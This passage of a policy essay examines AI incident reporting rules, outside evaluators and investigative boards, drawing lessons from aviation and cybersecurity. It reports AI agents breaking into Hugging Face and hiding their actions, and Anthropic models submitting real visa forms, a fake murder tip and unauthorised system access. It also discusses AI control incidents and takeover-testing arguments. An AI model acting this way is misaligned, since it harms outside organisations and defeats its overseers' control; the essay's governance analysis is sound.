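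The work is valuable, but it falls short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but judged that Altman had not yet met his commitment. He thought the pilot might satisfy a weaker promise to work with outside evaluators, which companies had made in a White House accord. OpenAI describes this as a first phase, so it may widen access later.

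A narrow assignment can leave the same gaps as the August inquiry did. An evaluator reviewing tests for deception might never hear of an overloaded software server, whereas one with general access might have learned of the June alarm from the responders. Even then, someone would have had to listen to the evaluator, and the testing had continued after OpenAI's own staff saw the message board.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that such programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. Apollo suggests that evaluators build each assessment around one of the company's safety claims and try to confirm or disprove it. OpenAI's claim about its monitoring would be a good one to test, because evaluators could run the monitor on the July transcripts and see when it raised an alarm.

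### Who controls the reports

Companies have gradually given evaluators more freedom to publish, but all still control their confidential information. In June OpenAI could approve or reject METR's whole post. In August it could remove non-public facts, but the researchers could reveal the terms of their work and whether the cuts had affected their conclusions.

Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over the reports of the METR team in its offices. It can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic already works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was also in early talks with Hugging Face, so the company that OpenAI's agents attacked could end up evaluating one of OpenAI's competitors.

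OpenAI's four assessors publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Its protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Apollo considered it essential that OpenAI let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Granting this right is a small burden for a company and helps readers a good deal, because a report that finds no problem means much less if the evaluators could not look where problems were most likely.

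An early test of these terms came on 5 November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Although the study did not investigate an incident, it shows how much redaction can remove. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

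METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know that something is missing. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, but readers have to trust its judgement because Anthropic chose to withhold that evidence. Readers of the NTSB's report on Flight 514, by contrast, could judge the board members' disagreement for themselves.

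The companies have an interest in secrecy, and sometimes the public does too, because a full account of how agents broke into Hugging Face could help somebody repeat the attack. But OpenAI could explain why its staff let the test continue on 27 June without revealing how to attack a server or train a model.

The assessors at OpenAI may produce fuller accounts. Transluce announced its six-week project on 13 November, so it will run until at least late December, and Apollo's four months of work will last into 2027.

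## Rules for reporting and investigating AI incidents

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the US State Department that an AI model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the practice copy failed to load, so the model found and submitted the real form. The model sent one application in May and 19 in August, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

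A day earlier, Anthropic had contacted the police in Philadelphia. On 18 July, a model running a test on randomly selected websites had reached a public site that collects information about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip, posing as someone who might know about a case. A filter flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the centre that checks such tips. According to the police account in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police nine days later, a delay the department called "unacceptable".

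On 9 October, Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also describes models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and getting round a fee or access token that protected data. Anthropic had notified each government agency involved and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also turned off internet access in all internal testing of its Claude models until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

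A reporting rule has to define which events count, who must be told about them and how soon. Most deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, but Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip and nine more to report it. Better monitoring could have shortened that delay by more than two months, compared with the week or so that a stricter deadline would have saved.

A company can miss incidents even when it is looking for them. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August while preparing records for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. All four happened in tests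 built by the same outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as serious as the four known cases. A company that never ran such a search would have had nothing to report, and a reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would never have begun.

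### California's threshold

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Frontier developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

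- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

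The Act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It also counts only harm that comes about in certain ways, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

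California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI. Their position makes sense under the first three definitions, because the attack caused no reported injuries and nothing suggests losses near $1 billion.

The fourth definition comes closer to fitting, because some agents had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so the exception for tests that elicit deception may not apply. But someone would still have to show that the deception made a disaster on the scale described in the Act materially more likely. The developer makes that judgement first, because it decides whether to file a report.

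The Act also exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, although officials may share them with the Governor, the legislature and the federal government. From 2027, the emergency office must publish an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information. Other developers might learn from a summary that agents sometimes escape their test environments, but they probably won't learn which fault to look for. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report.

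SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not retaliate against an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about its activities if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that those activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform senior management every quarter.

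These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains a software server might see the first sign of trouble, as happened at OpenAI, without clearly belonging to that group. Outside evaluators aren't covered because they are not employees. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation, but an employee can't rely on it if the alarming event broke no law.

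### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's approach but gives large developers 72 hours to report. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of harm. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to:

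- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is therefore enough, and so is damage to property far below California's $1 billion.

A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Each period begins when the developer learns that its model was involved. The first report can be brief, but the developer must send updates while the problem continues and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The code also requires an analysis of the root cause.

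OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn with one another. The Act's duties also depend on a company placing a model on the European market. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so it is unclear how far the duty to report would have applied if that model had acted alone.

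### The White House demand and the federal guidance

On the day Anthropic published its report, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force named after the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, declared that "SI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. The task force called this a national security obligation that was "not optional" and referred to a memorandum of understanding the administration had signed with frontier developers.

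Curi and colleagues noted that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or punish a company that stayed silent. The statement also didn't define "incident". Taken literally, it would require a developer to tell the government every time a chatbot gave a customer a harmful answer. The task force later put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of designing a reporting process. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the task force began work in mid-October. If the 120 days started then, they will end in February 2027.

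The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave more precise definitions in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). By their definition, an agent causes an "SI control incident" if it does something significant and "uninstructed" that undermines either the limits its operator set on a task or the measures meant to keep it under human oversight. The incident counts whether or not the agent affects anyone outside the company. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

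The definitions depend on what an agent did, not on how much damage it caused. They also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The two can be confused under ordinary cybersecurity rules. An agent that sends money without permission would cause a control incident, even if it hacked nothing. An agent that follows malicious instructions hidden on a web page would not, because the agencies count following an attacker's instructions as an instructed action.

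The word "uninstructed" could still cause disputes. The model that sent Philadelphia a false tip was supposed to interact with randomly selected websites, so its developer could argue that submitting forms was within the task. The agencies advise developers to tell agents exactly what a task includes and where its limits are, which would make that argument harder to defend.

The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Some address failures that had already happened at OpenAI. The agencies advise developers to restrict agents to approved communication channels, build ways to stop them quickly, and confirm that containment works before restarting them. They also advise developers to give outsiders a way to report problems. According to Hoefer, the guidance also calls for tamper-resistant logs, a root-cause analysis and a report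 afterwards.

The table applies each set of rules to the visa applications, including rules that did not exist or were not yet in force when the model sent the applications.

| Rules | Would the developer have to report? | How soon? | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Almost certainly not, since nobody was hurt and no catastrophe became more likely | 15 days after discovery | Up to $1 million per violation for a large developer |
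| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not, because it follows California's approach | 72 hours | Fines |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably not, because no serious harm followed | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's role | Fines |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | No, though it probably counts as a control incident | No binding deadline | Nothing |
| White House demand | Yes | "Immediately" | Not specified |

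The visa applications would fall outside the rules with established penalties. The federal measures that cover them are voluntary or have no stated penalty, so a company could have kept the episode quiet with little legal risk.

Federal rules may take a long time to close this gap. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyberattacks to CISA within 72 hours, but the requirement cannot take effect until the agency issues a final rule. That rule was still awaiting White House review in November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The law also places the duty on the organisation under attack, so it would not generally require a developer to disclose that its own agent was the attacker.

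More than 400 people attended NIST's workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists plans to update the agency's general guidelines on incident response, share information about incidents, and clarify which duties fall to developers, to the companies that deploy their models, and to users. Clarifying these duties matters because a business may notice an agent misbehaving but lack the records to explain why.

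### What GovAI would change

GovAI makes seven recommendations for state and EU law:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and use inside the company.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
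6. Try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would probably have brought the warnings at OpenAI to a regulator's attention before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents had taken over a server in June, during testing and before anyone outside had been harmed. A rule based on injuries or financial losses would not have required a report at that stage.

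Near misses are harder to define than deaths, though, and a broad definition could overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. Anthropic's 9.2 million flagged transcripts show how many false alarms an automated search can produce. NASA has experienced analysts and an established routine for sorting pilots' reports, but a new AI office would need a narrower definition or a lot of staff. It could start by requiring a report whenever an agent gets past a containment measure, because developers should already be monitoring for that and investigators can check it in the logs.

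Making AI agents traceable would help victims as much as regulators. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were the attackers, and nothing reported suggests the Philadelphia police knew an AI model had sent their tip until Anthropic told them. If an agent carried a reliable identifier, an affected organisation could contact the developer the same day. An identifier would help less against an agent that hides its identity or uses stolen credentials, so investigators would still need the developer's records.

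Rules on keeping data matter for the same reason. An airliner's flight recorders are built to survive a crash, but a company can delete an agent's transcripts, alter the test environment or stop running the model. Even a company with good intentions may do this while making its systems safe again. A rule could require the company to copy the evidence first.

The seventh recommendation addresses the problem at Reagan airport, where staff identified a hazard and a remedy but nobody with authority had to act. If a law requires only that incidents be reported, warnings could again accumulate without anyone having to act on them.

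### Candid reports and legal liability

Hoefer identifies a conflict in any reporting system that asks for useful detail, because information that could help other developers avoid repeating a failure could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove that the company was negligent. A candid report may explain what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short.

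A company's lawyers will therefore want to say as little as possible. In the simplest case, a company that cares only about cost will report an incident voluntarily if

cost of reporting < chance that the incident comes out anyway × cost if it does

Suppose a company would face $10 million in legal costs if it reported an incident candidly. It thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a hidden incident will become public, which would cost it $50 million. Hiding the incident has an expected cost of $5 million, so the company keeps quiet. A safe harbour that cut the cost of reporting to $4 million would change its decision. So would raising the cost of being found out above $100 million, or making discovery more than twice as likely through inspections and whistleblower protection.

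Part of the case for a safe harbour is that inspections and heavy penalties have limits. Inspectors are unlikely to find an incident among hundreds of millions of transcripts without the company's help. Heavy penalties discourage companies from searching if what they find will be used against them. Anthropic ran a very large search, reported less serious events that no state law appeared to cover, and drew criticism from the police and the White House. A competitor that had not searched would have avoided that criticism. The critics' complaint about delay was reasonable, but other companies could conclude that searching hard for small incidents brings mostly trouble.

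A 2022 American law on cyberattacks offers a precedent for protecting companies that report incidents. It bars courts from admitting the reports as evidence and protects companies from lawsuits over having submitted them. Federal and state agencies may not use information obtained solely through a report to regulate the company that sent it. Investigators can still prove the same facts from other evidence. Pilots' immunity works on a similar principle, but it covers individuals rather than companies.

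The main reason for caution is that pilots and AI companies have different incentives. A pilot usually gains nothing from making a mistake and would have died in a crash. An AI company may have saved money or released a product sooner by taking the risk that led to the incident. If reporting excused it from the consequences, it could take the risk, keep the profit and file a report when something went wrong. The victims of an attack would also lose evidence they needed for compensation. American employers improved after press releases about their neighbours largely because they feared the response, and a generous safe harbour would remove some of that fear.

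A narrower promise would avoid most of these problems. The law could keep the report out of court but leave the underlying logs, emails and testimony available, much as federal law excludes the NTSB's conclusions but allows its factual records. The protection could also depend on prompt reporting and exclude deliberate misconduct and repeated failures that the company had promised to fix. The company should still have to warn and compensate the people it harmed. GovAI recommends a pilot scheme, which seems sensible because nobody yet knows how much more companies would disclose in return for this protection.

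SB 53 offers confidentiality but no such immunity. Exempting reports from public records requests protects a company's reputation, but the state can still act on the reports. The White House demand was even less like a safe harbour. It included a threat that the government would not tolerate delay or inadequate corrective action, but offered nothing to a company that came forward early.

### What public databases can record

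Several public databases collect AI incidents without relying on companies to report them. The best known, the AI Incident Database, opened in 2020. Anyone can submit an article about harm or near harm from an AI system, and editors group articles about the same event under one numbered entry. The database now holds more than a thousand entries, on events such as self-driving car crashes, wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition, and scams using cloned voices. The AIAAIC Repository also covers wider controversies about AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify incidents in the news.

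A hospital considering an automated triage system can use these collections to look up how similar systems have failed, and a researcher can use them to show that a problem has occurred in several countries. NASA does something similar when it publishes pilots' accounts for other pilots to read.

But the databases mostly contain what journalists noticed. As with pilots' reports, a rise in their totals does not necessarily mean more harm, because it may reflect more people using AI or more press interest. The databases are also likely to miss events inside companies. As GovAI notes, the public learned about the recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, government evaluators and organisations that agents had attacked. No reporter could have found the four break-ins by Claude among 481 million private transcripts.

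News coverage can also get a cause wrong. Early reports on the Hugging Face attack gave a different motive from the one outside researchers found in the agents' written reasoning. A database's editors can record that the accounts differ, but they cannot question engineers or examine logs to find out which is right.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried a national board for investigating failures in computer security. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022 with 15 members, who kept their regular jobs. Some were senior officials from agencies such as the NSA, the FBI and the Justice Department, and the rest came from companies and other outside organisations. Robert Silvers, a DHS undersecretary, chaired the board, and Heather Adkins, a security executive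 at Google, was deputy chair.

The Board completed three reviews. Its first report, in July 2022, covered Log4j, widely used free software with a flaw that let attackers take control of computers. The Board warned that organisations would be dealing with vulnerable copies for a decade or longer. In 2023 it examined Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who had broken into large companies with simple methods such as taking over employees' phone numbers.

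The third report, published in April 2024, was much harsher. Hackers linked to China had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge credentials and read the email of senior American officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

The Board also got Microsoft to correct a public error. In September 2023, the company announced that it had probably found how the hackers obtained the key. Microsoft told the Board in November that this account was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Without the review, other companies might have kept protecting themselves against the wrong fault. Neither the Board nor Microsoft established how the key was stolen.

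Microsoft cooperated voluntarily. The Board had no power to compel documents or testimony, so a company with more to hide could have refused to take part or answered only the questions it liked. In 2023, DHS asked Congress to make the Board permanent and give it subpoena power, but Congress did not pass the proposal.

The Board's membership was another weakness. Executives from technology companies had relevant expertise, but they might have to judge a competitor, a customer or their own employer. The Board had members with such conflicts step aside. Dmitri Alperovitch took over as acting deputy chair for the Microsoft review because Adkins's employer competes with Microsoft. The government members had conflicts too, since their agencies buy software and are sometimes slow to detect attacks.

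The Board did not fully control its agenda either. Biden had ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers used a software update to enter several federal agencies. DHS directed it to review Log4j instead, and it never published a review of SolarWinds. Officials argued that others had already studied that attack closely. Even so, a board is not well placed to examine government failures if its parent department can choose what it investigates.

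On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the acting head of DHS dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the Board, citing a wish to eliminate the "misuse of resources". The Board was then reviewing Salt Typhoon, a campaign in which Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies, and it never finished the review. A president had created the Board by executive order and a department head could dismiss its members with a memo, whereas dissolving the NTSB would take an act of Congress.

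### Proposals for a federal investigator

Since the Hugging Face incident, several people have called for an AI investigator with stronger powers. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, made the case in *The Guardian* in September 2026. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarises their argument that no government agency had both the authority and the expertise to investigate the incident. State attorneys general had shown interest, but as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

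Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal body modelled on the NTSB that could demand documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. To address companies' likely objections, they propose that an investigation start only after a clearly defined trigger and cover only that incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and a single agency would take the lead so that a company would not face several inquiries at once.

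A rule limiting investigations to the incident would need to define "incident" carefully. OpenAI set the same limit for its outside researchers, which kept them from examining much of the cause. A federal investigator would need authority to trace the causes back through training, testing and management decisions, even if those causes began months before the incident.

Another difficulty is that NTSB investigations often take about a year, and an AI developer may have replaced the model that failed by then. Investigators could publish urgent warnings before finishing the full report, as the NTSB did after the Washington collision. They would also need people who can interpret an AI model's training and behaviour, but most of these people can earn far more at the companies under investigation. Working with outside specialists would help, though some have close ties to the industry.

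The choice of agency also matters. The White House has assigned a Pentagon official to design its reporting process, and the Pentagon buys AI from some of the companies that would report to it. The Pentagon may be a good place to send urgent warnings about national security, but it would be in an awkward position as an independent investigator if a military project contributed to an accident.

In November 2026, members of both parties proposed a new review board for cyber and AI incidents. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the plan after a series of technology outages, along with proposals for safeguards on AI agents used by the federal government and closer coordination between CISA and technology companies. A board established by Congress would be harder to abolish than the one that ended in 2025. Congress never gave that earlier board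 the power to compel evidence, which the new one would need to investigate a company that doesn't want to cooperate.

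## Whether AI development can meet the same conditions

To meet the same conditions, AI development would need an investigator with legal powers, which aviation has had for decades. The seven cases suggest what else it would need. The last row of the table covers the Anthropic models that submitted real visa applications and a false murder tip.

| Case | Who could report safely | Who investigated, and with what powers | What became public | Who had to respond |
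|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWA Flight 514 | Before the crash, United's pilots, but only to United; since 1976, anyone in aviation, through NASA | The NTSB, which chose its own questions | A full report, including the dissent | The FAA, which could refuse |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing staff, inside the company, though some feared the consequences | Before the crashes, Boeing employees acting for the FAA; afterwards, an expert panel and Congress | Almost nothing about MCAS until the first crash, then two detailed reports | Nobody, until the crashes forced the issue |
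| Washington collision | Controllers and airline pilots, mostly without fear | Before the crash, an informal group of controllers with no powers; afterwards, the NTSB | Some pilots' reports, but not the pattern in the radar data | Nobody had to answer the controllers; the FAA had to answer the NTSB |
| American workplaces | Workers, in law, though some employers punished them | OSHA inspectors, who could fine employers | Press releases about large fines | The employer OSHA had cited; its neighbours could ignore the news |
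| Bangladesh's factories | Before the collapse, nobody; afterwards, workers, in confidence | The Accord's inspector, backed by the threat of lost orders | Each factory's defects and repair plan | Factories, by fixed deadlines, and brands, by contract |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Some staff, under California law | OpenAI, and three researchers who depended on its permission | Accounts by both companies and the researchers | Nobody |
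| Anthropic's unintended actions | Some staff, under California law | Anthropic, searching its own records | Anthropic's account, without the victims' names | Unclear; the White House demanded remedies but named no penalty |

Where a warning made people safer, most of these things were true:

- people close to the hazard could describe it without risking their jobs or licences;
- the investigators chose their own questions and could obtain the evidence;
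- the findings reached others who ran the same risk;
- somebody with the power to remove the hazard had to respond, and paid a price for ignoring it.

The successes and failures differ most in whether anyone had a duty to respond. Nobody had to answer Washington's controllers, whereas a Bangladeshi factory could lose its customers if it ignored the Accord's inspectors. Safe reporting mattered less where outsiders could see the hazard, as OSHA's inspectors could see a missing guardrail. It matters far more at an AI company, where the evidence is in private transcripts and outsiders may not know that anything has happened. Seven cases are too few to prove that all of these conditions are necessary.

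Legislators could impose all of these conditions on AI developers. The objections that follow are about whether the conditions would help as much in AI development as they did in aviation.

### Accidents that nobody could foresee

The sociologist Charles Perrow began studying accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999; first published in 1984), he argues that two properties together make some accidents inevitable. One is *interactive complexity*, which means parts of a system can affect each other in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot quickly understand. The other is *tight coupling*, which means a change in one part rapidly changes others, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent.

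Adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature came loose inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, partly melting the core. Perrow's publisher gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Perrow concluded that people should not build a system with both properties if an accident would be catastrophic.

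A group of researchers disagreed and pointed to organisations that did dangerous work for years with very few disasters. They called these *high-reliability organisations* and studied two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams. They credited the good records to leaders who valued safety as much as performance, a culture in which junior staff could act on their own judgement, constant learning from small failures, and plenty of backup.

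Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticised both normal accident theory and high reliability theory. They pointed out that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors, limited how the sectors affect each other and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone landings in bad weather. The high reliability researchers themselves reported that people in these organisations knew almost everything technical about their work. Such cases offer little evidence about a system like the space shuttle, which flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems.

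But Dulac and colleagues also thought Perrow was too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, meaning backup parts and extra safety devices. Engineers can also remove a hazard, use a safer material or simplify the design. They can prepare for accidents without foreseeing every cause, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship.

In a commentary summarised by Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009), Perrow replied that these accidents will happen whether or not an organisation follows high-reliability practices, and that years of safe operation do not make a system any less complex or tightly coupled. This makes the theory hard to test, because if a complex system goes thirty years without a disaster, a supporter can say that it was simpler than it looked or that its accident is still to come.

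None of the fatal accidents in the seven cases clearly fits Perrow's description. Before the accidents, people had noticed the dangers in the Dulles clearance, in Boeing's simulator, over the Potomac and in the pillars of Rana Plaza. This evidence is weaker than it seems because people tend to write about accidents with ignored warnings, and hindsight makes the right warning easy to pick out.

The Hugging Face incident comes closer. Nobody at OpenAI had planned for agents to turn a software server into a message board, and the agents could act on each other's messages far faster than staff could read them. Even so, the remedy Dulac and colleagues recommend would have applied. The agents could not have created the message board if they had been unable to write to the server, or if each had had its own copy. Anthropic similarly reduced coupling by turning off internet access in its internal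 tests.

### Whether aviation's record can transfer

John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, describes accidents that come from the limits of what engineers can know, rather than from how a system's parts are arranged, as Perrow's do. In *Anatomy of a disaster*, Downer (2010) examined a 1988 Aloha Airlines flight on which part of the fuselage tore away, and used it to challenge the assumption that every failure must result from an error somebody could have foreseen.

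Downer explains in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* (2024) that a system working 99.99% of the time fails about once in 10,000 hours, so its engineers have to allow for anything likely to go wrong in 10,000 hours of use. Each extra nine makes that period ten times longer, and engineers then have to allow for stranger combinations of weather, wear and software. No test or model reproduces the world perfectly, so sooner or later something the engineers reasonably believed turns out to be false. Downer calls an accident caused this way a *rational accident*, partly because the belief was rational and partly because it is rational to expect such accidents.

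The critical systems of airliners fail less than once in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can establish that rate by testing. A fleet in service can, because 10,000 similar airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year would accumulate a billion hours in about 33 years. Downer credits the industry's safety to this experience in service, together with costly investigation of failures and a reluctance to change the basic design. The lessons from one generation of aircraft remained useful because the next was so similar.

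The supersonic airliner Concorde lacked that continuity. It had a new wing shape, new alloys and a much higher cruising altitude. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, while Boeing's 737s made more than 200 million. Concorde's single fatal crash, in 2000, made its safety record far worse than that of ordinary jets, although one crash is too little evidence for a precise rate.

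Downer concludes in *Rational Accidents* that aviation's methods transfer to other technologies much less easily than people assume. Nuclear reactors are few and vary widely in design, so engineers can learn less from one about the next. Aviation's methods seem even harder to apply to AI, because developers replace their models every few months and a new model may have abilities that no earlier one had.

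Some people inside aviation share the concern. Hayes and Skogstad (2025), in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, interviewed ten experts in aviation safety or AI. One worried that new versions would arrive so quickly that "we don't even have the time to look back" and assess the last. Another thought it almost impossible to trace a bad outcome from an AI system to what needed to change in its algorithm or training. For now, European and American regulators keep AI out of safety-critical aircraft systems and do not let software learn during a flight. An airline may collect new data, but the manufacturer must recertify any changed algorithm.

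Downer's argument is a strong reason to doubt that hiring good investigators will make a new model as reliable as an airliner, but a weaker reason to doubt that developers can prevent a failure from recurring. Models change quickly, but the arrangements around them change more slowly. The server that OpenAI's agents took over in June was still there in July, and all four break-ins by Claude came from tests built by one outside partner. Lessons about permissions, shared servers or who may stop a test can therefore stay useful across several models, even if lessons about how a particular model reasons do not.

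AI developers also have an advantage over aircraft makers, because they can keep a complete record of what an agent did and correct every copy of a model at once. Widely used systems also accumulate experience quickly. But developers learn little about rare, dangerous tasks from millions of ordinary conversations, much as thousands of smooth flights did not show how MCAS would behave when a sensor failed. Where a mistake could kill people, developers could adopt some of aviation's caution by using a fixed, well-tested version of a model and switching to newer versions only after those have a track record elsewhere. They would lose some of the benefits of the newest models, and this approach would not protect anyone from a dangerous model during its training.

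### Whether the first serious failure could be the last

People can learn from an accident only if someone survives it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that a failure of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would leave no survivors. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the book's website, explains that developers have to make an AI safe before it is powerful enough to kill everyone. Their safety measures must still work once it is that powerful, but developers can test them only before then.

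The two authors compare testing an AI before it can seize power to testing a would-be dictator. Suppose someone wants to make a colleague called Bob the dictator of a country, and first tests him as mock dictator of a small town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople were watching and could have overpowered him, so the test reveals little about what he would do with an army. Developers could try to fool an AI into thinking it had a chance to seize power, but an AI that falls for this is less capable than the one they are worried about.

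Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, expects AI to become safe gradually, as jet engines did. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview he gave as Meta's chief AI scientist, he compared his opponents' scenario to building the first transatlantic jet and sending it across the ocean untested with a thousand people on board. He argued that nobody would be that foolish and that it took decades of careful engineering to make airliners so safe. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the process. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, a collection of his statements, includes his prediction that mistakes in AI may harm some people, as cars and aircraft have, but "will not wipe out humanity".

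LeCun and his critics therefore agree that early versions of a technology fail, but disagree about how bad the worst early failure could be. The history of jet engines cannot settle that disagreement, because no engine failure could have killed all the engineers. LeCun needs a separate reason to think that AI failures will stay small. In the interview, he argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that designers could build AI systems unable to produce anything that breaks their guardrails. The models that attacked Hugging Face were not built that way, and they broke into another company while trying to pass a test, without any evident wish to dominate anyone.

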